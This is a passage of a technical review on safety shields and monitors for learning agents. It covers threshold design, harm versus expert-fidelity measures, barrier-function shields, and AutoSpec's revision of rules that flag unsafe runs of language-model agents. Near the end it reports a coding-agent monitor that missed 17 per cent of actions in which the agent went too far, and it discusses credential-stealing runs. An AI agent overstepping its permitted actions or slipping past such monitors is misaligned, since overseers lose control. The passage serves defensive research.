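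Support, confidence and the distance tolerance all measure how closely an action fits recorded behaviour. A probabilistic shield instead compares each action's computed risk of harm with a threshold, and this threshold sets how strict the shield is.

The current software by Pranger and Könighofer permits an action if its risk is at most δ, so a lower δ makes the monitor stricter. On the slippery grid beside the lava, they tested δ values of 0.01 and 0.001, which determine how far away the agent must stay. In a grid patrolled by an opponent, they set δ to 0.

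Jansen and colleagues also call their threshold δ, but a higher value makes their shield stricter. The shield compares each action with the safest one available in the same state. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The introduction to their 2020 paper describes δ as the amount by which an action may increase the risk, which suggests that a higher value is more lenient, but under the formal definition a higher value is stricter.

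Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) describe both kinds of threshold in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* and write the fixed one as λ. Brorholt and colleagues express their threshold as a probability of staying safe for the next h steps.

| Work | Condition for permitting an action | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | δ × risk ≤ lowest risk in that state | Stricter |
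| Könighofer and colleagues (fixed threshold) | risk ≤ λ | Looser |
| Pranger and Könighofer | risk ≤ δ | Looser |
| Brorholt and colleagues | probability of staying safe for h steps ≥ 1 − θ | Looser |

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also classifies an action as unsafe if its probability is above the threshold, so a higher threshold is looser.

A shield with a relative threshold is also lenient in dangerous states and extremely strict in safe ones, unlike a shield with a fixed threshold. Suppose the cart's risk of a collision is 0.30 if it brakes, 0.45 if it steers around the obstacle and 0.90 if it goes straight. A relative threshold of 0.5 permits braking and steering, because half of steering's risk is less than the risk of braking. A fixed threshold of 0.05 permits none of the three actions, so the shield falls back on braking, the least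 risky. If braking instead carries no risk and steering has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, the fixed threshold permits both, but any relative threshold above 0 blocks steering.

Jansen and colleagues chose a relative threshold because in some states every action is risky. They also let the strictness change during operation. If the agent stops making progress, the shield lowers δ a little to permit more actions, then restores it once progress resumes.

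Too strict a threshold can hurt performance. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained an agent to play a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all its apples first. The agent earned slightly less reward during training with a fixed threshold of 0.01 than with one of 0.5. The stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision, which gave its opponent time to finish first.

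Looking further ahead can also make the shield stricter. Brorholt and colleagues varied the number of steps it looked ahead while keeping θ at 0.05. In one environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a delayed danger. When the shield looked up to 75 steps ahead, the agent took the dangerous road, earning a reward of 9.57 with a violation rate of 40.1 per cent. At 100 steps or more, it took the safe road, and its reward fell to 5.12 and its violation rate to 0 per cent. Near the gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut the violation rate from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24. In the other three environments, the violation rate changed by less than 2 percentage points.

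A threshold on single decisions doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can choose a harmless action or one with a 0.1 probability of disaster. In the third, a 0.1 probability of disaster is unavoidable. Each risky action leads to disaster with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 if the agent acts safely afterwards, so a shield with a fixed threshold of 0.2 permits both. An agent that takes both risky actions has a 0.271 probability of disaster over the episode.

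Heck and colleagues propose two shields that track risk over the whole episode. For situations that did not arise, the optimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible, while the pessimistic shield assumes it would have acted as dangerously as possible. Suppose the risk limit for the episode is 0.2 and the agent tosses a coin to choose between the two actions in the first state. The safest possible policy has a risk of 0.1, which leaves a margin of 0.1. The coin toss uses only 0.045 of that margin, so the optimistic shield permits it. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst-case risk of 0.271, which must fall by 0.071 to meet the limit. The coin toss reduces it by only 0.0405, so the pessimistic shield blocks it.

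The pessimistic shield guarantees that the total risk stays within the limit, but in Heck and colleagues' experiments it was no more permissive than a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk. The optimistic shield never blocks a policy that meets the limit, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. In the experiments, it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

Caution about uncertain estimates can make an agent less safe. In an aircraft task, Brorholt and colleagues found that shields assuming the worst about uncertain probabilities did not always lead to safer policies. The agent found a mediocre route early and collected more data about it than about the alternatives. The shield then kept the agent on that route because the others looked riskier, although one of them may have been safer.

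## Error avoidance and fidelity to the expert as separate measures

A stricter monitor may reduce the harm an agent does (error avoidance), make the agent behave more like the expert (fidelity), or both. The two are easy to confuse when the rules come from a safe expert, because every intervention then replaces the agent's choice with what the expert usually did.

### Counting harm

Let h(s, a) be the probability that taking action a in state s causes a harmful event. The expected number of harmful events in an episode of T steps is

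H(π) = E[h(s₁, a₁) + h(s₂, a₂) + … + h(s_T, a_T)],

where policy π chooses the actions and the environment determines the states that follow. The lower this number, the better the agent avoids errors. For a monitored agent, π is the policy after the monitor's changes. The expert does not appear in the formula, so an agent can score well by behaving in ways the expert never did.

*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) uses a more general version. It replaces h with a cost, which can be higher for an injury than for a scratched shelf, and discounts later costs by γ.

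What counts as harm depends on the setting, so someone has to define it. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, note that a robot spilling liquid is a serious hazard in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory. They report that research on imitation learning has no agreed definition of safety and has mostly measured how often a robot completes its task. They also define safety in terms of success, treating a policy as safe within a region if it achieves its highest success rate from there. A robot could meet this definition even if it knocked over a lamp while completing its task.

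### Measuring resemblance

The simplest measure of fidelity is agreement on the recorded states. For N recorded pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ), it is

agreement(π) = (1/N) Σ π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

the expected share of recorded states in which the agent would take the expert's action. A designer can calculate it from the log without running the agent. But the log contains only states that the expert reached, and *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) points out that a low error on such states does not establish that a car can drive.

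A second measure compares what the agent and the expert do when each acts alone. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there:

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the sum runs over all time steps t from 0. Fidelity is high if d_π is close to the expert's distribution d_E. One way to measure the distance is the total variation,

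TV = ½ Σ |d_π(s, a) − d_E(s, a)|,

which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Studies of driving often use a simpler distance. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) takes the average distance between the simulated car and the position of the human driver at the same moment in the recording.

Fidelity in the second sense does limit harm. If H_γ is the expected number of harmful events with later ones discounted, then

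H_γ(π) ≤ H_γ(E) + TV / (1 − γ).

An agent that visits the same states as a safe expert equally often, and acts the same way in them, is as safe as the expert. Papadopoulos and Vouros build their method on a bound based on this idea, but they note that small departures from the expert can lead to harm. With γ = 0.99, a distance of only 0.01 allows one additional harmful event per episode. The bound also doesn't show that an agent that behaves nothing like the expert is unsafe, since such an agent may still do no harm.

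### Why reward measures neither

Reward combines everything the designer wants, and progress on the task can outweigh harm. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested this with a marble maze, where the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole. In their version, the ball also had to stay out of a circle and on one side of a line, but the reward ignored both constraints. An agent trained only for reward earned the most, −11.31 per game, and broke the constraints 1.99 times per game. ICRL, which infers constraints from demonstrations, earned −11.88 with 1.54 violations. Their method, which limits how far the agent departs from the demonstrations, earned the least, −13.46, with 0.087 violations. Ranking the three agents by reward reverses their order by safety. The result also supports imitation, since the agent that kept closest to careful demonstrations was by far the safest.

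Reward does not reliably indicate fidelity to the expert either. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), simulated cars learned to reach a destination without colliding or leaving the road. They almost always reached it, but they drove so fast that their position along the direction of travel differed from the human driver's by an average of 13.33 metres.

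### Scoring the delivery cart

The delivery cart's log shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose a learning agent drives the cart and meets the 1,000 recorded states. Near an obstacle it brakes 60 per cent of the time and otherwise drives straight on. In the corridor and on the open floor it goes left or straight with equal probability, and it never swerves. A harmful event occurs whenever it fails to brake near an obstacle or fails to swerve for a pedestrian. (The operator twice steered safely around an obstacle, but this learner never does.)

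Without a monitor, the learner matches the operator on average in 200 of the 400 corridor states, 258.5 of the 517 open-floor states and 46.8 of the 80 obstacle states. The total is 505.3, or 50.5 per cent. It fails to brake in 32 obstacle states and hits all three pedestrians, which makes 35 harmful events.

| Rules enforced | Agreement with the operator | Expected harmful events |
|---|---|---|
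| None | 50.5% | 35 |
| Keep left | 69.7% | 35 |
| Brake | 53.7% | 3 |
| Brake and keep left | 72.9% | 3 |
| Brake, keep left and swerve | 73.2% | 0 |
| Brake and swerve | 54.0% | 0 |

The keep-left rule raises agreement by 19.2 points but prevents none of the 35 harmful events. The braking rule raises it by only 3.1 points but prevents 32 of them. Adding the swerving rule, which the Karlsruhe filter discards, would raise agreement by a further 0.3 points and prevent the remaining three. Agreement gives every state the same weight, so the 400 corridor states affect it far more than the 83 dangerous ones.

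In a more extreme case, a cart that copied the operator in every state except the 83 dangerous ones would agree with the operator in 91.7 per cent of states but do harm 83 times. Another cart that swerved for pedestrians and braked everywhere else would do no harm, but it would agree with the operator in only 8.1 per cent of states and never deliver anything.

All of these figures assume that the cart stays in the states the operator visited. They do not estimate H(π) for a real shift, because a cart driving itself would soon reach other states, and its first collision might end the shift.

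### A random novice under expert rules

Müller and colleagues tested their safety layer on an untrained agent that chose its actions at random. They ran the agent without a monitor, with the filtered rules, and with the unfiltered rules, and compared its reward with that of the trained expert, whose 15,000 recorded steps were the source of the rules.

In CartPole, an agent earns one point for every step it keeps the pole up, to a maximum of 500. The unmonitored novice earned between 8 and 95 points per episode. With the unfiltered rules it matched the expert in some episodes but dropped to 167 in others, and the filtered rules gave a similar result.

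In LunarLander, the expert had the highest average reward, followed by the novice with the unfiltered rules, the novice with the filtered rules close behind, and the unmonitored novice. With the filtered rules, the novice matched the expert in some episodes, but its reward fell further in bad episodes than it had in CartPole. These results are too mixed to support Müller and colleagues' broader conclusion that the safety layer alone can achieve the expert's performance in simpler environments such as LunarLander.

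BipedalWalker is a task with continuous actions in which a two-legged robot has to learn to walk. Under either set of rules, the monitored novice never had a good episode and did no better than the unmonitored novice.

These experiments measure reward, which Müller and colleagues argue reflects safety because serious mistakes such as a crash bring a large penalty. In CartPole, reward and safety are closely related, since an episode ends early only if the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. But an episode of 95 points and one of 167 each contain one failure. The share of episodes that fall short of 500 points would measure error avoidance directly. In LunarLander, the reward also depends on how close the craft comes to the landing pad and how much fuel it burns. A higher average could therefore mean fewer crashes, or crashes nearer the pad. The study reports neither the number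 of crashes nor the monitored novice's agreement with the expert, so it cannot show whether the rules improved error avoidance or fidelity to the expert.

Using a random novice causes a further difficulty, because almost any sensible instruction helps an agent that acts at random, whether the instruction prevents an accident or just contributes some skill. The unfiltered rules prescribe an action in every state, so the novice makes no decisions under them.

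A monitor may do much less for an agent that is already competent. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applied the same safety filter to a weak and a strong imitation policy, each controlling a robot arm. The task was to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The filter reduced the weak policy's violations by 63.6 per cent. The strong policy spilled a single sweet in one trial, both with and without the filter. The novice experiments therefore probably overstate what the Karlsruhe rules would do for a trained agent. They also cannot show how often the rules would overrule good decisions, because a random novice makes few.

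### Driving studies that report both measures

Recent research on automated driving often reports both collisions and resemblance to human drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a driving policy by self-play, in which every simulated car uses the same policy and learns from meeting copies of itself. In a second version, they cloned a policy from 30 minutes of human driving and then penalised the learner for departing from it. They compared both versions with SMART, an imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving. In the tests, each policy drove one car while all other road users followed their recorded paths.

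The realism score in the table measures how closely features such as speed and distance to other vehicles match those in recorded human driving. A higher score means a closer match.

| Policy | Realism | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.680 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.725 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| SMART, imitation from 52 days of data | 0.755 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

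A little human data made the cars both more human-like and less likely to cause a collision. The remaining collisions were also milder, with the share above 15 miles per hour at impact falling from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. But the most human-like policy caused more than twice as many collisions as the one trained with 30 minutes of data. The policy with the fewest collisions was therefore neither the most nor the least human-like.

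The result also depends on what counts as harm. The human data made the cars leave the road more often. If leaving the road is as bad as a collision, the totals are 2.7, 2.1 and 2.7 per cent (an episode could contain both). The middle policy's advantage is then much smaller.

A realism score can reward mistakes. In *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025), some recordings contained collisions caused by sensor noise, and agents that repeated them scored higher. In another case, the recorded driver turned into a car park, and the simulated car received a low score for driving straight on, although this was acceptable and kept it on the road. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* notes that the score also includes collisions and departures from the road, so it does not measure fidelity alone. Chang and colleagues' policy strayed further from the human paths than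 the best imitation model did (4.10 metres compared with 1.47), but it collided and left the road less often.

Plans that stay close to the human path can also end in failure. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), a driving model repeatedly planned its path a few seconds ahead. Its plans were a median of 1.2 metres from the human path in episodes that ended in a collision, compared with 2.0 metres in completed episodes. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because collisions may be more common in slow, dense traffic, where all distances are shorter.

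A second test by the same researchers avoids that problem because it compares plans made in the same state. They smoothed each plan so that the car could follow it more easily. For a model called UniAD, this moved the plans an average of 3 centimetres further from the human path, but the model's overall driving score, which combines safety, comfort and progress, rose from 27.8 to 37.3.

*Sequence of Expert* (2025) also finds that the planners that predict human driving most accurately are often not the ones that drive best. In *Lao Siji* (2026), four changes to a driving system's training each added between 3 and 18 at-fault failures. Longer training on recorded human driving added the most, although it produced the most accurate predictions of the human path among comparable versions.

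The two measures can also improve together. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, let a model drive in simulation and trained it to return to the human path when its own errors took it off course. Compared with training on recordings alone, this reduced collisions by up to 27.0 per cent on one dataset and 79.5 per cent at busy junctions, and the model followed its route equally well.

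### From a safe expert to a safe agent

The claim that copying a safe expert makes an agent safe rests on four premises:

1. The expert's recorded behaviour was safe.
2. The rules capture that behaviour.
3. The rules cover the states that the agent reaches.
4. An action that was safe for the expert is also safe for an agent that continues differently.

If all four hold, the monitor makes the agent take a safe action in every state it reaches. Each can fail independently.

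In BipedalWalker, the expert was not safe. The trained agent that supplied the demonstrations never solved the task, and its reward dropped sharply in some episodes. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts their assumption of a safe expert and that errors in the demonstrations carry over into the rules. They do not think this explains the whole failure, because even flawed demonstrations should have produced an occasional good episode. They suspect that the task is too complex for an agent without a strategy of its own. The rules were also very coarse, with only two intervals for each joint's command. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the failure was due to the unsafe expert.

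Human experts are not always safe either. Seo and colleagues consider it hard for one person to provide demonstrations that are both safe and efficient, and even the marble maze demonstrations contained a violation.

The rules do not fully capture what the expert did. The cart's filter removes the operator's response to pedestrians, and a minimum confidence of 0.95 allows a rule to contradict the expert in almost one case in twenty.

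A close copy can also break limits that the original respected. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) converted agents trained to manage a mobile phone network into readable formulas and rules. These earned 78 per cent of the original agent's reward in one task and 87 per cent in the other. The conversion is designed to imitate the original agent, so Lu and colleagues use a separate shield to keep the network within its limits. The shield corrects actions that break the network's technical specifications and falls back on previously verified actions when it detects a risk.

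Rules learned from demonstrations may not cover the states the agent reaches. For example, a rule for pedestrians cannot be learned from a log without pedestrians. In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026), an ordinary imitation method called GAIL failed to imitate the expert and accumulated many violations when it encountered obstacle arrangements absent from the demonstrations. Methods that also learned a safety function violated the constraints less as training went on.

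The unfiltered Karlsruhe rules have complete coverage, but this does not solve the problem, because they merely extrapolate in critical situations that the expert never encountered.

An action that is safe for the expert may be unsafe for a different agent, because its safety depends on what the agent does next. Let H^μ(s, a) be the expected number of harmful events if the agent takes action a in state s and policy μ makes all later decisions. The demonstrations provide evidence that H^E(s, a) is low, where E is the expert's policy, but safety for the monitored agent requires a low H^{π_∇}(s, a), where π_∇ is that agent's policy.

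Suppose a lander is far from its pad. An expert who heads for the pad has a 1 per cent chance of crashing, and a novice who does so has a 60 per cent chance. Either pilot has a 5 per cent chance of crashing if they land where they are. The expert is right to head for the pad, but a rule that makes the novice do the same raises the novice's risk of crashing from 5 to 60 per cent.

This happened to the novice in LunarLander. The filtered rules are especially prone to this because they can start a manoeuvre and then leave the novice to finish it. The unfiltered rules also prescribe the rest of the manoeuvre, so the agent continues as the expert would, to the extent that the decision tree is accurate. This may be why the novice did slightly better with the unfiltered rules.

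*Lao Siji* describes a similar failure in driving. Making the car stop in exactly the same place as the human, and for exactly as long, brought no clear improvement. Stopping had been safe for the human, who moved off in time. The car sometimes moved off late, and the vehicle behind, which was following its recorded path and could not react, ran into it.

### Putting safety first and recording critical situations

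One of the two remedies Müller and colleagues suggest is to rank safety above the task. In LunarLander, landing without an accident would be essential and landing on the pad secondary.

Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, had already tested something similar with 20 people who flew a simulated lunar lander. Their automatic assistant had no information about where the person wanted to go. It calculated commands that would keep the craft upright, slow and away from obstacles. If the craft came too close to an obstacle, the assistant took over. Otherwise, it sent no thrust if the person's command worked against its own, and let the person's command through if it didn't.

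People completed 96.0 per cent of flights safely with the assistant and 38.5 per cent without it, but the assisted flights were less like the ones they had managed on their own. In the environment without obstacles, successful flights took an average of 27.0 seconds with the assistant and 15.5 without it. The average final speed was 7.9 metres per second instead of 23.6, and the craft ended 2.7 degrees from upright instead of 45.5.

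This ranking worked because Broad and colleagues wrote the safety objective by hand and learned a model of how the craft moves. The Karlsruhe method was supposed to make both unnecessary. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) also puts safety first. After each imitation step in training, its method takes several steps that move the policy's actions towards a safe set. The method needs that set in advance.

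Seo and colleagues obtain the ranking from demonstrations alone, using one group of experts who are safe but possibly inefficient and another who are efficient but possibly unsafe. The method trains a policy to stay as close as possible to the efficient experts while only taking actions that the safe experts took in the same states, regardless of how often they took them. Seo and colleagues prove that a policy that meets this condition exactly will, with high probability, never enter an unsafe region.

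A monitor for the delivery cart could use the same condition and allow every action that the operator took at least once in a given situation. The operator went straight 8 times in the corridor, so the cart would no longer have to keep left there and could also go straight. Near an obstacle it could brake or steer around it, and for a pedestrian it could only swerve. The learner would then score 54.0 per cent agreement with no harmful events, the same as in the last row of the cart's table. It would imitate the operator less closely than under the two rules that the Karlsruhe filter keeps, but it would be safer. However, a single reckless action in the log would make that action permissible, whereas a minimum confidence of 0.95 would normally filter it out.

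The other remedy is to record only critical situations. The cart would be left with the braking and swerving rules, so it would get the same score, but a careful expert rarely gets into critical situations.

*Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) describes a method that pushes a simulated quadrotor towards danger while an automatic expert flies it, so that the recordings include recoveries. A policy trained on these recordings flew safely in 73 per cent of simulated trials, compared with 41 per cent for ordinary behaviour cloning. On a real quadrotor, the rate for ordinary behaviour cloning fell to 25 per cent, while the rate for the policy trained with disturbances stayed about the same. The improvement supports concentrating on critical states, but the expert relied on a model of the quadrotor's dynamics, and the disturbances would be too dangerous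 with a human pilot on board.

Better recordings of critical situations fill gaps in coverage, but they would not necessarily have prevented the crashes in LunarLander. Even in a critical situation, such as a fast descent far from the pad, the expert headed for the pad. A safer rule would have to come from a demonstrator who landed wherever the craft was, but the Karlsruhe expert had trained on a reward that favours the pad.

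## Learning from examples of danger as well as of good conduct

Examples of danger may also lead to safer rules. Suppose the delivery cart's operator never drove closer than 1.5 metres to a shelf. The log alone cannot show where the danger begins, but if someone adds a few states at 0.3 metres and labels them dangerous, the danger zone must extend at least that far from the shelf. A reviewer can also label driving straight down the corridor as safe, which gives a learning method a reason to permit it even though the operator nearly always kept left.

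### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns such labels into a check on actions. It assigns a number h(s) to every state s. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, set three conditions for it:

- h(s) ≥ 0 in every safe state;
- h(s) < 0 in every dangerous state;
- wherever h(s) ≥ 0, the agent's action leads to a next state s′ for which (h(s′) − h(s)) / Δt + α(h(s)) ≥ 0.

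Here Δt is the length of a time step, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The third condition limits how fast h may fall. The permitted rate shrinks as h approaches zero, so the agent has to slow its approach before it reaches the boundary.

For the cart, let h be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance the cart needs to stop. Let α(h) = h, and let the cart make two decisions a second. The third condition then allows h to lose at most half its value per step, so h never becomes negative. At 4 m/s the cart needs 4 metres to stop. When it is 10 metres away, h is 6, and keeping its speed for one step lowers h to 4, which the condition allows. When it is 5 metres away, h is 1, and keeping its speed would lower h to −1. A shield based on h forbids this but allows braking at 2 m/s², which leaves h at 1.

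This function works because it takes speed into account. If h were only the distance minus 1 metre, it would be 2 for a cart 3 metres from the obstacle at 4 m/s, although a collision is already unavoidable. Even full braking would reduce h to 0.25 in one step, so no action would satisfy the third condition. Yang and Sibai's definition excludes such functions because it requires a suitable action to exist in every state that h classifies as safe.

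### Showing a robot what is too close

Yang, Chen and their co-workers at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed SECURE to let people without training in robotics define safety for a robot. The method learns h from these people's examples. Demonstrating a collision would put someone at risk, so people demonstrate near-dangerous states, which the robot would have to pass through before doing harm. For example, a person holds an arm where it feels too close to a stationary robot. SECURE treats these states as dangerous. If the three conditions hold and the near-dangerous states completely surround the harmful ones, the robot can never do the harm.

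A neural network learns h by minimising

Σ max(−h(s), 0) over the safe states + Σ max(h(s), 0) over the near-dangerous states.

The first sum penalises negative values in safe states, and the second penalises positive values in near-dangerous ones. Yang and Sibai add a term for the third condition, but SECURE's training omits that term, so some states may have no suitable action. SECURE enforces the third condition with a shield while the robot runs.

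The shield monitors a policy that has learned the task by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). This method trains a policy to behave so much like the demonstrator that a classifier cannot tell them apart. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It samples a batch of actions from the policy and uses a model of the robot's dynamics to predict where each one leads.
2. If no more than 10 per cent of them satisfy the third condition, it samples again with a wider spread in the directions where it has found danger.
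3. It averages the actions that satisfy the condition.
4. It executes the average if that also satisfies the condition, and otherwise the safe sample closest to it.

A single safe action could take the robot away from its goal, but the average of many reflects the policy's intended behavior. The last step is necessary because an average of safe actions can be unsafe. When Yang and colleagues replaced the average with a randomly chosen safe action, the share of dangerous episodes in a driving task rose by 18.0 percentage points.

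The experiments compared SECURE with behaviour cloning and with AIRL alone. In a driving simulation, a car had to reach a target among 16 randomly moving cars. In another simulation, a robot arm had to push a tall block without toppling it. A real robot also had to cut tofu while a person's arm got in its way, with ten trials per method.

| Task | Method | Task success | Dangerous episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
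| Driving | Behaviour cloning | 17.9% | 65.7% |
| Driving | AIRL | 46.8% | 75.4% |
| Driving | SECURE | 49.2% | 4.2% |
| Block pushing | Behaviour cloning | 22.7% | 72.3% |
| Block pushing | AIRL | 52.9% | 31.3% |
| Block pushing | SECURE | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| Tofu cutting | Behaviour cloning | 70% | 100% |
| Tofu cutting | AIRL | 80% | 100% |
| Tofu cutting | SECURE | 90% | 0% |

These figures measure error avoidance directly. In the driving task, SECURE removed most of the danger but hardly changed the success rate. At least 46 per cent of its drives avoided danger but never reached the target. In block pushing, safety and success improved together, probably because toppling the block also makes the task fail. The tofu task had no dangerous episodes in ten trials, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be about one in four.

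Yang and colleagues also tested SECURE with twelve people. In less than an hour, each person guided a robot arm through placing a cup of coffee, then showed which arm positions and cup angles they considered safe or unsafe. In a second session, each participant reached for a book while the robot served the coffee, and rated the robot after each of twelve episodes. The researchers varied whether the policy and the barrier function came from the participant's own data or from everyone's.

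Participants gave the highest ratings to a policy trained on everyone's data combined with a barrier function trained on their own. This combination scored 35.4 out of 42 for safety, compared with 31.3 to 35.3 for the others, but the differences were not statistically significant. One participant felt that a robot with the shared barrier function was aiming the cup at their face, while another found it too cautious. All four combinations used the shield, so the study does not show whether people would have felt less safe without it.

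SECURE assumes that every state in the task demonstrations is safe, that people can supply undesirable states, and that the designer knows how each action changes the state. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrating undesirable states may be too dangerous on real roads. They describe their results as empirical evidence of safety and do not claim a guarantee.

### How much the labels contribute

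Behaviour cloning and AIRL had neither danger labels nor a shield, so comparing them with SECURE cannot separate the effects of the two. Yang and Sibai came closer to isolating the effect of the labels by training the same kind of filter with true labels and with labels inferred from safe demonstrations. With true labels, their simulated quadrotor reached its goal in 98.0 per cent of trials, compared with 77.2 per cent with inferred labels, and it crashed far less often. With the barrier function method of Lindemann and colleagues, which also learns from safe demonstrations alone, the quadrotor crashed in 75.0 per cent of trials.

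The advantage of true labels depended on the task. In balancing an inverted pendulum, the filter with inferred labels failed in 0.2 per cent of trials and the filter with true labels failed in 0.6 per cent. The true labels also came from a reference barrier function that could classify any state, which a person could not do.

*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* does not need labeled states because it treats the expert's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe. This assumption becomes less accurate as the learner improves, because more of the states it visits are safe.

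Examples of danger are usually scarcer than examples of safe behaviour, and SECURE can fail abruptly when they are too scarce. In the driving task, SECURE still worked with one near-dangerous state for every two safe ones, and the collision rate was 5.0 per cent. With one for every four, the network classified every unsafe test state as safe, and the collision rate rose to 73.7 per cent, about the same as without a shield. In block pushing, a ratio of one to four was still enough, but at one to ten the block fell in 37.0 per cent of trials.

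Yang and colleagues also reversed some of the labels to imitate careless users. They describe SECURE as robust to such errors, but in block pushing, reversing a quarter of the labels cut the success rate from 99.3 to 32.0 per cent. In the driving task, randomly reversing half of the labels raised the collision rate only from 3.3 to 5.3 per cent. This is puzzling because reversing that many labels in a balanced dataset leaves almost no information about which states are dangerous. The low collision rate may therefore depend less on the content of the labels than the main results suggest.

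### Revising written rules from labelled runs

Labels can also improve rules that people have already written. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that use a language model to run code or control a household robot. The rules combine predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about a single step, such as whether it deletes files or whether the robot is carrying liquid. The rules flag a run as unsafe if any of them applies at any step. People label whole runs as safe or unsafe and don't have to identify the step that caused the harm.

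A false alarm is a safe run that the rules flag, and a miss is an unsafe run that they let through. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe runs that the rules flag. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2C / (2C + A + M),

where C is the number of unsafe runs caught, A the number of false alarms and M the number of misses. Unlike support and confidence, these measures show whether a rule separates harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour.

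To find useful changes, AutoSpec uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. It searches for a hypothesis that, together with background facts, implies every positive example and no negative one. It uses the misses as positive examples and the false alarms as negative ones. AutoSpec looks for the hypothesis with the fewest predicates, which makes the result easier to read and less likely to fit the examples by chance.

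In Ma and colleagues' illustration, the only rule at first flags every network call, and people have labelled 10 runs unsafe and 15 safe. One revision goes through four stages:

1. AutoSpec applies the rule to the labelled runs and collects its errors. They include nine false alarms from harmless scripts that use a package manager, a program that installs software.
2. Inductive logic programming identifies the use of a package manager as a predicate that distinguishes these false alarms.
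3. AutoSpec proposes edits. It can add a condition, add an exception, drop a condition or add a new rule.
4. It tests every proposal on the labelled runs and keeps the one with the best F1 score, provided that it improves on the current rule. Here it adds an exception for package managers.

The rules still miss one case, a script that steals login details. It reaches the network through another program, so the predicate for network calls does not detect it. In the next revision, AutoSpec adds a rule that flags runs in which the agent reads credentials and contacts an external host. Ma and colleagues state that both must happen at the same step, but in their example they happen at different steps. To catch such a sequence, someone would have to write predicates that take earlier steps into account.

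The tests of AutoSpec used 191 runs of code-writing agents and 100 runs of simulated household robots. The baselines included the original expert rules, a language model that classified each run after seeing ten labelled examples, and a version of AutoSpec without inductive logic programming.

| Domain | Method | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Expert rules | 31 | 1 | 0.698 |
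| Code | Language model | 0 | 12 | 0.813 |
| Code | AutoSpec without logic programming | 0 | 26 | 0.480 |
| Code | AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 0.980 |
| Household | Expert rules | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| Household | Language model | 9 | 4 | 0.881 |
| Household | AutoSpec without logic programming | 0 | 26 | 0.667 |
| Household | AutoSpec | 4 | 3 | 0.933 |

The same procedure corrected the expert rules for code, which were too strict, and those for household robots, which were too lenient. It cut false alarms in code by 94 per cent. In the household tasks, it removed 32 misses but added four false alarms. Ten practitioners rated the revised rules easier to understand and modify than the language model's decisions.

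Ma and colleagues describe these as results on held-out runs, but the household figures include all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, even any that AutoSpec learned from. Both of AutoSpec's F1 scores also match its scores on the training runs. In a separate, more informative test, AutoSpec learned from 70 per cent of the runs and was tested on the remaining 30 per cent. Its F1 scores were 0.957 for code and 0.842 for household tasks.

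Even these scores may overstate performance in everyday use. Ma and colleagues generated the safe code runs to avoid triggering the security predicates, which made them easier to separate from the unsafe ones. About half of all runs were unsafe, a far higher proportion than most agents would produce. In the main household test, AutoSpec flagged 4 of 48 safe runs and caught 49 of 52 unsafe ones, for a precision of 0.925. If only 1 run in 100 were unsafe, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.10, or roughly nine false alarms for every unsafe run caught.

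A monitor that is used often therefore needs a very low false alarm rate, which may mean accepting more misses. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that a system the AI company Anthropic uses to check its coding agent's actions raised false alarms on 0.4 per cent of real traffic and missed 17 per cent of actions in which the agent had gone too far.

### Who supplies the labels

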